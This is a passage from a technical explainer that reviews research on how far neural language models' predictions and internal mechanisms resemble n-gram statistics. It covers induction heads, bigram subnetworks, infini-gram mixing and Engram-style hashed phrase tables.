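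log P(word) ≈ a + b × log(word frequency) + c × log(5-gram probability) + d × similarity

The 5-gram probability comes from stupid backoff. Similarity measures how close the word's embedding is to the average embedding of the words before it, so "honey" scores high in a sentence about bees. The numbers a, b, c and d are the values that best fit the equation to that snapshot. The share of variance explained, R², is 1 if the equation gives every log probability exactly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average.

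R² peaked early in training, when word frequency had its greatest influence, at between 0.86 and 0.98 depending on the model. A network at that stage has learned that "the" is common and "refrigerator" is rare, but not much about when to use either, which is why the equation fits well. R² then dropped sharply and levelled off, staying at 0.5 or above even in the largest models. It fell furthest in the largest Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI trained and published for this kind of study. By then these models were doing better than the smaller ones on standard benchmarks, so Michaelov and colleagues think the larger models' predictions probably reflect more complex cues.

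So the 98% is the best fit for any model, at the moment when it most resembled an n-gram model. The equation estimates the probability of the word that actually came next, so 98% is not the share of cases in which the counts and the network would choose the same word. Much of the variance is the difference between common and rare words, which any competent predictor must get roughly right. The equation also uses similarity, which is not an n-gram statistic because it depends on embeddings and on the whole preceding sentence.

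The later figure is more informative about a finished model. If R² is 0.5, the equation's typical error is about 71% as large as the error from always guessing the average log probability, compared with 14% if R² is 0.98. Three crude properties with fixed weights therefore account for a good deal of what a trained model does, but the equation still makes large errors on individual words.

Michaelov and colleagues also trained a transformer and two designs without attention, Mamba and RWKV, on the same text in the same order. Their log probabilities had a correlation of at least 0.93 from the 80th training step onwards. Such similar predictions from networks that process text in quite different ways are good evidence that one cannot infer how a model works from what it predicts. Other researchers have found circuits inside transformers that do compute n-gram statistics, but they had to look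 at the internals to find them.

### Larger models

Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, found a similar effect of model size with a different kind of text. They took 3,085 sentence beginnings that psychologists wrote for experiments, and compared Pythia's predictions with 5-gram scores from Wikipedia. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, was 0.57 for the model with 70 million parameters and 0.44 for the one with 2.8 billion.

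At least 100 people had also supplied the next word for each sentence. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", their five most common answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". The top five for a Pythia model with 160 million parameters included "new", which often follows "a" but has nothing to do with bees. The model with 2.8 billion parameters had "colony" and what was probably the first piece of "wasp" instead. In general, the larger models came closer to the human answers, which correlated only weakly (0.18) with the 5-gram scores.

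The clearest pattern is that larger models rely less on the shortest contexts, though the evidence on size is not entirely consistent. Michaelov and colleagues found that larger models moved further from word frequency and other short n-gram statistics, but that small and large models ended up with about the same correlation with longer ones. Nguyen found almost no change in agreement with n-gram rules between models of 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. But he tested a narrow range of sizes and chose the best rule in hindsight, which can hide a change in which rules fit.

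All of these models are small by current standards, and none was post-trained. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, compared with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B. I expect a current model's predictions to match short n-gram counts less closely, but these experiments cannot confirm that.

### Matching the longest passage

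Five or seven tokens is a short context, so perhaps these comparisons are unfair to counting. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removed the limit. Its model finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the context that also occurs in the training text, then counts which tokens came next there. If the last 15 tokens occur in the training text but the last 16 do not, it predicts from the 15.

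A table of all such runs would be impossibly large, so infini-gram stores the text with a sorted index. The index lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to one another, so the program can count them by finding the first and the last. The method takes seven bytes of storage per token, and each count takes a fraction of a second. Liu and colleagues indexed 5 trillion tokens this way.

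Using a smaller collection of 360 billion tokens, with documents that overlapped heavily with the test text removed, infini-gram gave the actual next token a probability above one half in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model built from the same text. When the longest match had at least 15 tokens, the figure was above 75%. But the median match had only six tokens, so most contexts matched text in the collection for only a few tokens.

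This is close to the experiment with Lempel-Ziv that Shalizi wanted. Unfortunately infini-gram has no usable perplexity of its own, because it gives zero probability to any token that never followed the longest match. Liu and colleagues therefore mixed its predictions with those of a neural network:

P = λ × P(infini-gram) + (1 − λ) × P(network)

For example, suppose λ = 0.3 and the network gives a token a probability of 0.2. If infini-gram gives the token a probability of 1, the combined probability is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. If infini-gram gives it 0, the combined probability is 0.14. The researchers chose the weights using separate text, with a different weight for cases where the match had only one known continuation.

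Mixing in infini-gram's predictions, drawn from 1.8 trillion tokens of text, reduced the test perplexity of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 4.65 to 3.95. The 13-billion-parameter version reached 4.42 with infini-gram, better than the larger model alone. GPT-Neo 1.3B's perplexity also fell, from 8.61 to 7.36, even though it had been trained on the same collection that infini-gram searched, so the gain did not come only from extra text.

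Mixing a network with the longest match would change nothing if both already made the same predictions, so the improvement shows that their predictions differ and that the counts contain details the network had not retained. *What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026), however, compared losses on TinyStories for equal contexts of up to 32 tokens, and at the longer lengths deep transformers did better than either plain counts or infini-gram. Liu and colleagues warn that the mixture may be worse at writing text, because infini-gram sometimes predicts an irrelevant token and the model then continues from it.

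The researchers also ran the comparison on text written by neural networks. When each token was drawn at random from the more probable ones, the matches in Llama 2 70B's text were similar in length to those in human writing. Infini-gram predicted the networks' text about as well as it predicted text by people, so a high rate of agreement with counts is partly due to patterns in English itself.

### Agreeing on everything except the verb

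Infini-gram was good at finishing words such as "hippopotamus", at common phrases such as "born in", and at completing "Trinity College" once it had the first token of "Trinity". It was much worse at predicting the first token of a name, which depends on knowing a fact. That first token carries most of the information in "educated at Trinity College", but an average over tokens weights them all equally.

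Two models can make the same predictions for almost every word and still get opposite results on a task. For example, a 100-word passage might contain two sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are missing". Model A predicts the verb from the subject, and gives the correct form a probability of 0.9 and the wrong form 0.1. Model B predicts it from the nearest noun, which reverses those probabilities. The models give identical probabilities for the other 98 words.

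The two models have the same top choice for 98% of the words. Their average losses differ by 2 × ln(0.9 / 0.1) / 100, or about 0.044, which makes B's perplexity only 4.5% higher. But A gets both verbs right and B gets both wrong, so on a subject–verb agreement test made up of such sentences, A would score 100% and B would score zero.

Real disagreements are more frequent than this. A story in Nguyen's test had about 220 tokens, so at 78% agreement the model's top choice differed from even the best rule's on about 48 of them, and from backoff's on about 95. Many of these differences may be harmless, such as a choice between "play" and "run". The percentage doesn't show how many matter. To find out, researchers need tests in which the counts favour one answer and the correct rule favours another.

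### What networks learn first

The early peak in the 98% result is part of a wider pattern. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) reported that the predictions of four language models first approached word frequencies and then moved away from them. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, described models as learning n-grams early in training and then gradually improving on rarer ones. Michaelov and colleagues found that the correlation with single-word frequencies peaked first, then the correlation with bigrams, and so on up to 5-grams.

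Neural networks also learn simple statistics before complex ones outside language. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) proposed that networks in general do this, and Belrose, Pope and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024). The simplest statistics of a set of images are the average value of each pixel and how pairs of pixels vary together. The researchers edited images of one class, such as aeroplanes, so that these statistics matched those of another class, such as birds. After about 1,000 of 65,536 training steps, one type of network assigned over 40% of the edited images to the new class, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The effect faded later in training, as the networks came to depend on more complex patterns.

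Belrose and colleagues proved that n-gram frequencies are the equivalent statistics for text. Each token can be represented as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place for that token. Multiplying the entry for "San" at one position by the entry for "Francisco" at the next gives 1 if the text has "San Francisco" there and 0 otherwise, so the average product over many texts is the frequency of that bigram. Statistics of pairs of entries correspond to pairs of tokens, statistics of three entries to three tokens, and so on.

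They then generated text from unigram and bigram models and measured how well Pythia predicted it at different points in training. The loss reached a low point between steps 64 and 256 of 143,000, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again in the larger models. The network behaved much like a short n-gram model in that first stage, then less so as it learned more about real text. The second fall has a different cause. Late in training, the loss on the bigram text decreased from the beginning of each sequence to the end, which suggests that the network was adapting to the statistics of the text in its context, something a fixed table of counts does not do.

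Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (June 2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, concluded that transformers learn the most abstract patterns first, which seems to suggest the opposite. They invented a language in which every sentence has a word from each of four categories, M, N, P and Q, in that order. The categories have subcategories, and each subcategory of P can precede only one subcategory of Q. Their model learned the four broad categories by step 24,000, the larger subcategories by step 69,000 and the smallest by step 134,000.

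At step 15,000 of a training run, after a word from one subcategory of P, the model's 40 most probable words were exactly the 40 words in Q. But the model had not yet separated the subcategories, and it ranked some Q words that never followed that P word above others that did. A bigram table could not make this mistake. It would have counts only for the permitted Q words, and backing off to word frequencies would not rank the remaining Q words above words from M, N or P. The model was treating Q as a class, much like the n-gram models that sort words into classes before counting.

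The two findings are compatible because Belrose and colleagues varied how many tokens a pattern covers, while Wang and colleagues varied how broad its categories are. "A word from Q follows a word from P" is an abstract pattern, but it covers only two neighbouring tokens. A network could learn such short, broad patterns first and refine them later. The transformers in the June study were tiny, with one layer, one attention head and four numbers per embedding for a vocabulary of 170 words. A model that small may have to group words together, so the result may not carry over to full-sized models.

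The order might also come from the data. *Position* (2026), an essay on why researchers should study networks during training, raises the possibility that networks learn the most frequent patterns first, and that these tend to be the simple ones. In the invented language, every sentence provides an example of Q following P, but only a quarter provide an example for any one of the smallest subcategories.

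Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, studied an artificial grammar in which the strength of each pattern is known. The grammar generates a sentence by splitting each hidden symbol into two or three others until only visible tokens remain. Parley could calculate the loss of a model that used only the last few tokens, and the lower losses of models that also inferred the hidden symbols. During training, the transformers' loss fell in steps that matched these values. The transformers first used bigram and trigram statistics, and later inferred the hidden symbols one level at a time. They could not have done this by storing the sentences, because there are more than 10^16 possible sentences of a single shape.

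## Do neural networks count n-grams inside?

A network can make the same predictions as an n-gram model without working like one inside. To find out how it works, researchers examine its parameters and internal activity, or switch parts of it off and measure what changes. They have found several parts that work much like n-gram models. Some hold statistics about word pairs in the training text. Others compute statistics from the prompt, which a table of corpus counts cannot do.

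### The bigram table in every transformer

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, start with a transformer that has no blocks at all. It converts the current token into an embedding, then converts the embedding directly into a score for every possible next token. The whole model is a product of two matrices:

T = W_U W_E

W_E holds the embedding of each token, and W_U holds an equally long list of numbers for each possible next token. To score "Obama" after "Barack", the model multiplies the embedding of "Barack" by the list for "Obama", number by number, and adds up the results. Without attention heads, the model can't use tokens before the current one, so it predicts best when each score matches the logarithm of a bigram probability. Training therefore pushes T towards a bigram table.

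The two matrices store the table T in compressed form. With 50,000 tokens and embeddings of 512 numbers, T has 2.5 billion entries, but the matrices together have only about 51 million parameters. Training therefore cannot set each entry independently, and tokens with similar embeddings get similar predictions.

Larger transformers contain the same product. Each block adds its output to the representation instead of replacing it, so the original embedding still contributes to the final scores. Other parts of these models also predict the next token, and Elhage and colleagues found that the product often covers word pairs that no general rule explains, such as "Barack Obama".

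### Skip-trigrams

With one attention layer, a model can also use an earlier token. Elhage and colleagues studied one-layer models without feed-forward layers and described them as a bigram model plus a collection of "skip-trigrams". A skip-trigram consists of an earlier token, the current token and the next token, with a gap of any length after the earlier one. For example, if "keep" occurs earlier in the sentence and the current token is "in", the next is likely to be "mind". Engineers had already built n-gram models that used patterns with gaps, and Goodman tested some in 2001.

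An attention head splits each skip-trigram into two parts. Its query and key matrices determine how much weight "in" puts on the earlier "keep". Its value and output matrices determine which next tokens "keep" makes more probable, whatever the current token is.

The split causes mistakes that a table with separate entries would avoid. Suppose one head learns both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Both "in" and "at" put weight on "keep", and "keep" raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The head therefore also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the parameters.

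Even a one-layer model is not exactly a sum of independent skip-trigrams. Softmax makes the attention weights add up to 1, so the weight on "keep" also depends on every other token in the context.

### Neurons for particular words

The feed-forward layers contain something closer to individual table entries. The first matrix in such a layer produces a list of numbers, called neurons. Each active neuron (one above zero) adds its own fixed list of numbers, multiplied by the neuron's value, to the representation, which makes some next tokens more probable and others less. A neuron that is active for only one word therefore works rather like one row of a bigram table.

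Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that respond to particular tokens in OPT, a family of Meta models ranging from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They called a neuron a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activity and it was active at least 95% of the time when those tokens occurred. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors. One responds to "weather" in its various spellings and promotes "patterns" and "conditions". Another responds to "school" and "schools" and promotes "district". The researchers also found neurons that respond to particular pairs and triples of tokens.

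Voita and colleagues searched the first half of the network. In the largest model, that half has about 1.2 million neurons, and fewer than 1 in 200 of them were token detectors. Together, the detectors covered over 10,000 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Many of the other neurons were never active on a varied collection of more than 20 million tokens.

More than 80% of the token detectors also lower the score of the token that activates them. Voita and colleagues interpret this as the network removing information about the current token as it shifts to predicting the next one. But a bigram table would also give "weather" a low probability directly after "weather", so a simpler explanation is that the detectors could be acting like a bigram table.

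Some other neurons respond to a token's position in the text, whatever the token is, and have no counterpart in an n-gram table. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten of these neurons together cover every position in the context.

### Removing the bigram parameters

Voita and colleagues recorded when neurons were active, which does not show how much the network depends on them. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) tested this by removing parameters. They first searched for a small set of parameters that could make bigram predictions by itself. They froze a trained network and gave each parameter a number between 0 and 1 that determined how much of it to keep. They then trained these numbers so that the network's predictions would match bigram probabilities with as few parameters as possible. By the end, nearly all the numbers were close to 0 or 1, so the researchers could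 keep one group of parameters and set the rest to zero.

In Pythia 1B, a set of 1.4 million parameters (0.17% of those outside the embeddings) had losses on individual tokens that correlated at 0.959 with those of a bigram model, compared with 0.632 for the complete network. In networks of every size tested, the match stopped improving once the set reached roughly 10 million parameters. The first feed-forward layer contained more of the selected parameters than any other layer.

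When Chang and Bergen removed the small set from the full network, its loss rose sharply and it repeated a single common token. Removing a random set of the same size, spread over the layers in the same way, had almost no effect.

The experiment shows only that the rest of the network depends on these parameters, not that a language model is a bigram model with refinements. Chang and Bergen also found that the first layer turns the representation of the current token into something much closer to a prediction of the next one. Later layers work on the result, so damage to that step would ruin every prediction, including those that have little to do with word pairs.

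The 0.17% figure is also somewhat misleading, because the search always kept the embeddings, which make up about a fifth of Pythia 1B's parameters. Chang and Bergen put the trained embeddings into a network whose other parameters were random, and searched again with no limit on the number of parameters. They found a set with a correlation of 0.986, compared with 0.987 for the trained network. A search like this can therefore find a bigram predictor in untrained layers. This is one reason they don't claim that the full network makes a hidden bigram prediction and then revises it.

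### Copying a made-up name

Corpus counts are no help with a name that an author has just invented. Suppose a story has a character called Zorvik, which the model reads as two tokens, "Zor" and "vik", and suppose that "vik" never follows "Zor" in the training text. The prompt is "Zorvik opened the door. Everyone greeted Zor". A bigram table has no count for the right continuation, but a transformer can predict it with an induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two attention heads in different layers produce the prediction:

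1. The head in the earlier layer copies information from each token to the token after it. The representation of the first "vik" now includes the fact that "Zor" came before it.
2. The induction head, in a later layer, computes a query from the current token, the second "Zor". The query matches the key of any position where the previous token was "Zor".
3. The first "vik" has such a key, so it gets a high score. If its score is 6 and the other eight positions score 0, softmax gives it about 98% of the weight.
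4. The induction head copies information from that position, which raises the probability that "vik" comes next.

A model with one attention layer cannot do this, because the match in step 2 uses the output of step 1.

An induction head uses the same parameters for any pair of tokens. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by giving the model a sequence of random tokens followed by a copy of it. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^235 different sequences of 50 tokens, so the test sequence is almost certainly not in the training text. An induction head still raises the probability of the correct token throughout the copy. The network has learned a procedure for finding what came next earlier in the prompt, and it applies that procedure to whatever tokens the prompt contains.

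A bigram table built from the prompt alone would also predict "vik". Some older speech recognisers used a similar component, called a cache, to keep counts from recent text alongside the main n-gram model. An induction head is therefore fairly close to an n-gram model built from the prompt, but not to the usual table of corpus counts. The difference matters for new text, because the head can use a word pair after a single example in the prompt.

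### Learning to count

An induction head that has several earlier occurrences to copy from can do more than repeat one of them. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small transformers on sequences built from two or three different symbols. Each sequence was generated by a Markov chain with its own randomly chosen probabilities. Memorising the training sequences therefore didn't help, and the transformer had to estimate the probabilities from the current sequence.

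The best estimate of the probability that symbol j follows symbol i is, to a close approximation:

P(j | i) = (c_ij + 1) / (N_i + k)

Here c_ij is the number of times j has followed i so far, N_i is the number of times any symbol has followed i, and k is the number of different symbols. Suppose there are three symbols, and A has occurred eight times, followed by A five times, B twice and C once. After the next A, the estimates are 6/11 for A, 3/11 for B and 2/11 for C. This is an ordinary bigram model of the sequence with a simple form of smoothing.

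Transformers with two attention layers learned to make almost exactly these predictions, in stages. At first they gave every symbol the same probability. They then predicted each symbol from how often it had occurred in the sequence, regardless of the current symbol. After a long period of little improvement, the loss dropped quickly and the predictions shifted to the bigram estimate. By then the first layer attended to the previous symbol, and the second layer attended to the symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. Models of natural text also learn corpus n-grams in this order, shortest first.

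The simpler unigram solution seems to have slowed learning. When Edelman and colleagues trained on chains in which the frequencies of the symbols carried no information, the transformers learned the bigram solution much faster. A one-layer transformer never learned it. For chains in which each symbol depended on the previous two, a transformer with three heads per layer went through unigram and bigram stages before learning the trigram solution.

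These networks count n-grams in the sense that their output closely follows a formula based on counts. But Edelman and colleagues chose a task for which counting is the best possible method, so the result shows that a transformer can learn to count n-grams without showing what it does with ordinary text.

### Invented languages

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, used a task for which counting is not the ideal method. They generated random artificial languages, each from a machine with 4 to 12 hidden states. In each state the machine emits one of up to four possible symbols, and that symbol determines the next state. The ideal predictor would work out the machine from the examples and keep track of its state. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one language, and none of the test languages had appeared in training.

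In an eight-layer transformer, the researchers found a version of the induction head that matched the last two tokens instead of one. Heads in the second and third layers copied information from the previous token, so later layers had access to the two tokens before each position. If the text ended in "nh", a head in the fifth layer then attended to whatever had followed "nh" earlier in the prompt.

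The researchers also compared a 12-layer transformer's predictions with those of other methods, using the same distance measure as Nguyen, where 0 means the distributions are identical.

| Compared with the transformer | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Learned reweighting of n-gram frequencies from the prompt | 0.16 |
| 3-gram model of the prompt, with backoff | 0.21 |
| Baum–Welch, a standard method for inferring hidden states | 0.31 |
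| True distribution of the language | 0.36 |

The transformer was closer to a 3-gram model of its prompt than to the language that generated the prompt. A transformer with only two layers was closer to a 2-gram model (0.20) than to a 3-gram model (0.25), which suggests extra layers let a network match longer contexts.

However, part of the distance from the true distribution was unavoidable, because the comparison covered the first 100 symbols of each prompt, which is often too little text for even an ideal learner to identify a language with up to 12 states.

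The learned reweighting, which came closest to the transformer, is itself a small neural network. It learns how to combine the frequencies of each token after the last two tokens, after the last one, and overall. The distance of 0.16 is good evidence that these frequencies contain most of the information the transformer used, but it doesn't show that the transformer combined them by a fixed recipe such as Katz's. With enough training data, transformers also predicted the true distribution better than the n-gram models did, so some of their departures from the counts were improvements.

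Akyürek and colleagues also trained probes, which are simple models that predict a given fact from a network's internal activations. Probes on the transformers were more accurate than probes on other kinds of network, both at recovering n-gram frequencies and at detecting whether the machine had been in the same state at two different positions. The second result may mean that the transformers tracked the states to some extent, but the last few symbols often reveal the state, so n-gram information could explain some of that result.

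Heads that match n-grams in the prompt also help with ordinary text. Building them into language models with 340 million parameters lowered perplexity by up to 6.7%.

### Larger models

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use its prompt to improve its predictions, in large models. They measured this ability by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. They also suggested that the heads in large models match tokens that are similar but not identical. A head could then help to translate a sentence by finding a word's counterpart in another language and producing a translation of what came next. For small models, they had evidence from removing heads. For large models, their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning was only a correlation: the heads appeared at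 the same point in training as most of the improvement in that ability.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, removed attention heads from 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters and found that which heads matter depends on how one measures in-context learning. One common test gives the model ten examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, and then a new word. The model cannot copy the right answer because it is not in the prompt. For this test, the important heads were function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task.

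To identify these heads, the researchers averaged each head's output over prompts that demonstrate a task. They then inserted that average while the model read a prompt with the answers shuffled. If this made the correct answer more probable, the head's output carried information about the task.

Some heads act as both induction heads and function-vector heads to a degree, so Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while keeping the strongest function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy on the tasks about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads reduced it much more. Induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads on Olsson and colleagues' measure, the drop in loss over a long text, in all but the smallest models, although the difference narrowed as the models grew.

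*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same division in a standard transformer and two newer designs, one that gains layers during training and one that runs the same layers repeatedly. Removing induction heads did more harm at tokens later in the text. The newer designs depended on these heads more than the standard one did, so induction heads are not limited to old or small models.

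In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, while none changed in the other direction. They suspect that learning to copy helps a model learn the more abstract mechanism, but they have not tested this by blocking induction heads during training.

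Induction heads in large models also rely on more than a match with the current token. If "A" is followed by "B" in some parts of a prompt and by "C" in others, the model must determine which parts resemble the current one. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested language models on sequences in which a hidden context determined which token followed which. It identified "context matching heads", which encode that hidden context. Switching them off made the induction heads much less accurate at finding the right token, while switching off the same number of other heads had far less effect.

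### The unexplained part

Nobody has measured what fraction of a large model's computation these parts account for. Counting parameters is only a rough guide, because a small part can be essential, as Chang and Bergen found. The feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but Elhage and colleagues left them out of their analysis of bigrams, skip-trigrams and induction heads. Voita and colleagues explained a small share of the neurons in those layers, nearly all of them in the first half of the network.

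Chang and Bergen's correlations for complete networks give another rough estimate. Squaring the correlation of 0.632 for Pythia 1B shows that bigram statistics account for about 40% of the token-to-token variation in its loss. For the smallest Pythia model, the figure is 54%. Including longer n-grams and copying from the prompt would raise these numbers by an unknown amount.

The mechanistic reading is therefore true of only some parts of a transformer. The embeddings and early layers store statistics about word pairs, and some attention heads compute n-gram statistics from the prompt, but function-vector heads and position neurons do neither. Most of the feed-forward computation, especially in the later layers, remains unexplained. It could include many more stored word sequences, general rules, or both.

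## What happens when a real n-gram table is added to a language model?

Some of the unexplained computation in a transformer's feed-forward layers may consist of looking up stored phrases. In 2026 several groups built language models with a separate table for short token sequences. Researchers can enlarge, shrink or switch off such a table, which is much harder to do with phrases stored in a network's ordinary parameters.

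### How Engram works

The best-studied design is Engram. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* because a transformer cannot look up a phrase directly and has to work out a familiar name over several layers. They cite an earlier experiment on "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the word "Wales", the network's representation stood for a country in the first three layers, a royal title in the next two, and Diana herself only in the sixth.

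Engram adds tables at two of the network's 30 layers. For each token, it does the following:

1. It normalises the last three tokens, so that "Apple" and "apple" count as the same token. This shrinks the vocabulary by about 23%.
2. It turns the last two tokens, and separately the last three, into row numbers. It does this with hash functions, which are fixed pieces of arithmetic that always give the same row for the same tokens. There are eight hash functions for each length, each with its own table.
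3. It reads a short list of numbers from each of the 16 rows and joins them into one list, e.
4. It multiplies e by two learned matrices to get a key k and a value v.
5. It multiplies v by a number between 0 and 1, called the gate, and adds the result to the network's representation.

Hashing is necessary because there are far too many possible pairs and triples of tokens to give each its own row. Many sequences therefore share a row, but two that share a row in one table almost certainly have different rows in the other seven, so the network can still distinguish them.

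The gate is:

α = σ( norm(h) · norm(k) / √d )

In this formula, h is the network's current representation, d is the number of entries in h, and norm rescales a list of numbers to a standard size. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns a score of 3 into about 0.95 and a score of −3 into about 0.05. The key depends only on the last two or three tokens, while h also reflects earlier text because it has passed through attention. For example, the rows for "Milky Way" might hold information about the galaxy, which the gate can suppress in a sentence about chocolate bars.

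The rows contain learned numbers instead of counts. Gradient descent adjusts them along with the rest of the network, toward values that help the later layers. Engram finds an entry the same way an n-gram model does, but it retrieves a learned representation instead of a list of next-token probabilities.

### Trading experts for table rows

Cheng and colleagues tested how large the table should be when the model's total size is fixed. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each feed-forward layer consists of many small networks, called experts, and only a few run for any one token. Most of a table's rows also go unused for any one token, so they could replace experts with rows without changing the total number of parameters or the computation per token.

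Loss was lowest when 20–25% of these spare parameters were in the table. In a model with 9.9 billion parameters, loss fell from 1.7248 without a table to 1.7109 with one, which lowers perplexity by about 1.4%. With around 60% in the table, which left 43 of the original 99 experts, the model did about as well as it had with no table, and with more than that it did worse. Even the models with the largest tables kept their attention heads and the same amount of computation per token, so the experiment didn't test a table by itself.

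A single table in a 12-layer model worked best in the second layer. Before the first round of attention, the gate has no context to use, and by later layers the network has already done much of the computation that the table could save. Removing the gate was one of the changes that raised the loss most. Adding four-token sequences to a table of fixed size made the model slightly worse, probably because they took space from shorter and more common ones.

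### Better reasoning from a phrase table

The main comparison was between two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, trained on the same 262 billion tokens. One had 72 experts per layer to choose from, while the other had 55 and a 5.7-billion-parameter n-gram table.

| Test | Without table | With table |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts, many about obscure subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
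| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| HumanEval (writing programs) | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 |

Scores on the two tests of factual recall improved least, although one might expect a phrase table to help most with facts. Cheng and colleagues explain that with the table, the early layers no longer have to rebuild fixed phrases, which leaves more layers for everything else. As evidence, they found that the fifth layer of the model with the table most resembled about the twelfth layer of the model without it. However, they made this comparison at the last token of named entities, where a phrase table should help most, so it doesn't show that the network gained seven layers for solving a mathematics problem.

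The table also improved retrieval from long texts. The researchers took versions of the two models with equal pretraining loss, trained both further on texts of about 32,000 tokens, and compared them. On a test of finding several facts hidden in a long text, the model with the table scored 97.0 and the one without it scored 84.2. On a test of following a variable through a chain of assignments, the scores were 87.2 and 77.0. A table that uses only the last three tokens cannot find something thousands of tokens back, so the attention heads must have done this. The proposed explanation is again that the heads had less local work to do.

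### Switching the table off

Cheng and colleagues then suppressed the table's output in the trained model. On tests of factual knowledge, the model kept only 29–44% of its original score, with TriviaQA the lowest. On reading comprehension, where the answer is in the passage, it kept 81–93%.

The network had never run without its table during training, so some of the damage may come from the sudden change rather than the loss of stored information. For this reason, the researchers put little weight on tasks that mix several abilities and report only the two extremes. Training stored facts in the table when one was available, but a table isn't necessary for storing them. The model trained without one scored 48.8 on TriviaQA, almost as high as the model with one, so it must have stored most of the same facts in its other parameters.

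The design was soon used in much larger models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek, 2026) describes a released model with 196 billion parameters in Engram tables and 552 billion in the rest of the network. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set every row of that model's tables to zero. Accuracy on PopQA dropped from 52.4% to 15.6%, though the wrong answers were still well formed. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell much less, from 82.8% to 68.4%. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, another released model with hashed n-gram tables, PopQA accuracy fell from 39.6% to 26.7%. The larger models seem to keep many well-known facts outside the table and rely on it more for obscure ones.

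Chen and colleagues also recorded when the DeepSeek model used its table. In the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", the gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". In general, the gate was larger for rarer sequences, so the network used its table most where an ordinary n-gram model's counts would be least reliable.

The same sequence could also have very different effects in different contexts. One row for "a good" had a strong effect in "key to a good holiday" and almost none in "there is a good and clear reason", whereas an n-gram model would give the same prediction after "a good" every time. Those were the extremes of 288 cases, but for a typical row in the later of the two table layers, the squared gate was still about four times larger in its stronger uses than in its weaker ones.

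Finding the row for "Pianoplayers" also doesn't answer the question. If a marker such as "Answer:" follows the question, the last few tokens before the author's name contain nothing about the book. The network has to carry what it retrieved at the title forward to the answer and combine it with the question's request for an author. The row serves more as information about the book, stored under a short phrase, than as a record of which word came next.

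### A table that the network ignored

In *Think Twice*, Vollmer (2026) trained two models with hashed tables for sequences of two and three tokens, and both learned not to use them. After pretraining, the average gate was at most 0.0031 everywhere. Deleting the larger model's 1.77-billion-parameter table changed the model's loss by less than 0.001.

Vollmer suggests two reasons. First, the models' early layers already combined the last four tokens before the table's output arrived, so the table was redundant. Second, each table had only about 1.7 million rows, so too many sequences shared each row. The second reason seems weak by itself, because Engram worked with tables of about 2.3 million rows. A difference that may matter more is that Vollmer's gate depends on the network's current state but not on the retrieved vector, so it cannot adjust to how useful the retrieved row is. Because of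 a software error, parts of the network also trained with a different method than Vollmer intended.

Adding a lookup table therefore does not always help a language model. Chen and colleagues also cite work by Zhen Bi's group in which such tables helped with some scientific reasoning problems and hurt performance on others.

### What the table needs to contain

*A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (2026) gave each common phrase its own row, and the loss was no better than with a table of the same total size in which phrases share rows. Separate rows should have helped if the table's benefit came from recording common phrases accurately. The paper suggests that sharing may even be useful, because it forces similar sequences to use the same entry. But a hash function ignores meaning, so most sequences that share a row are unrelated. A simpler explanation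 is that the network already handles the most common phrases well.

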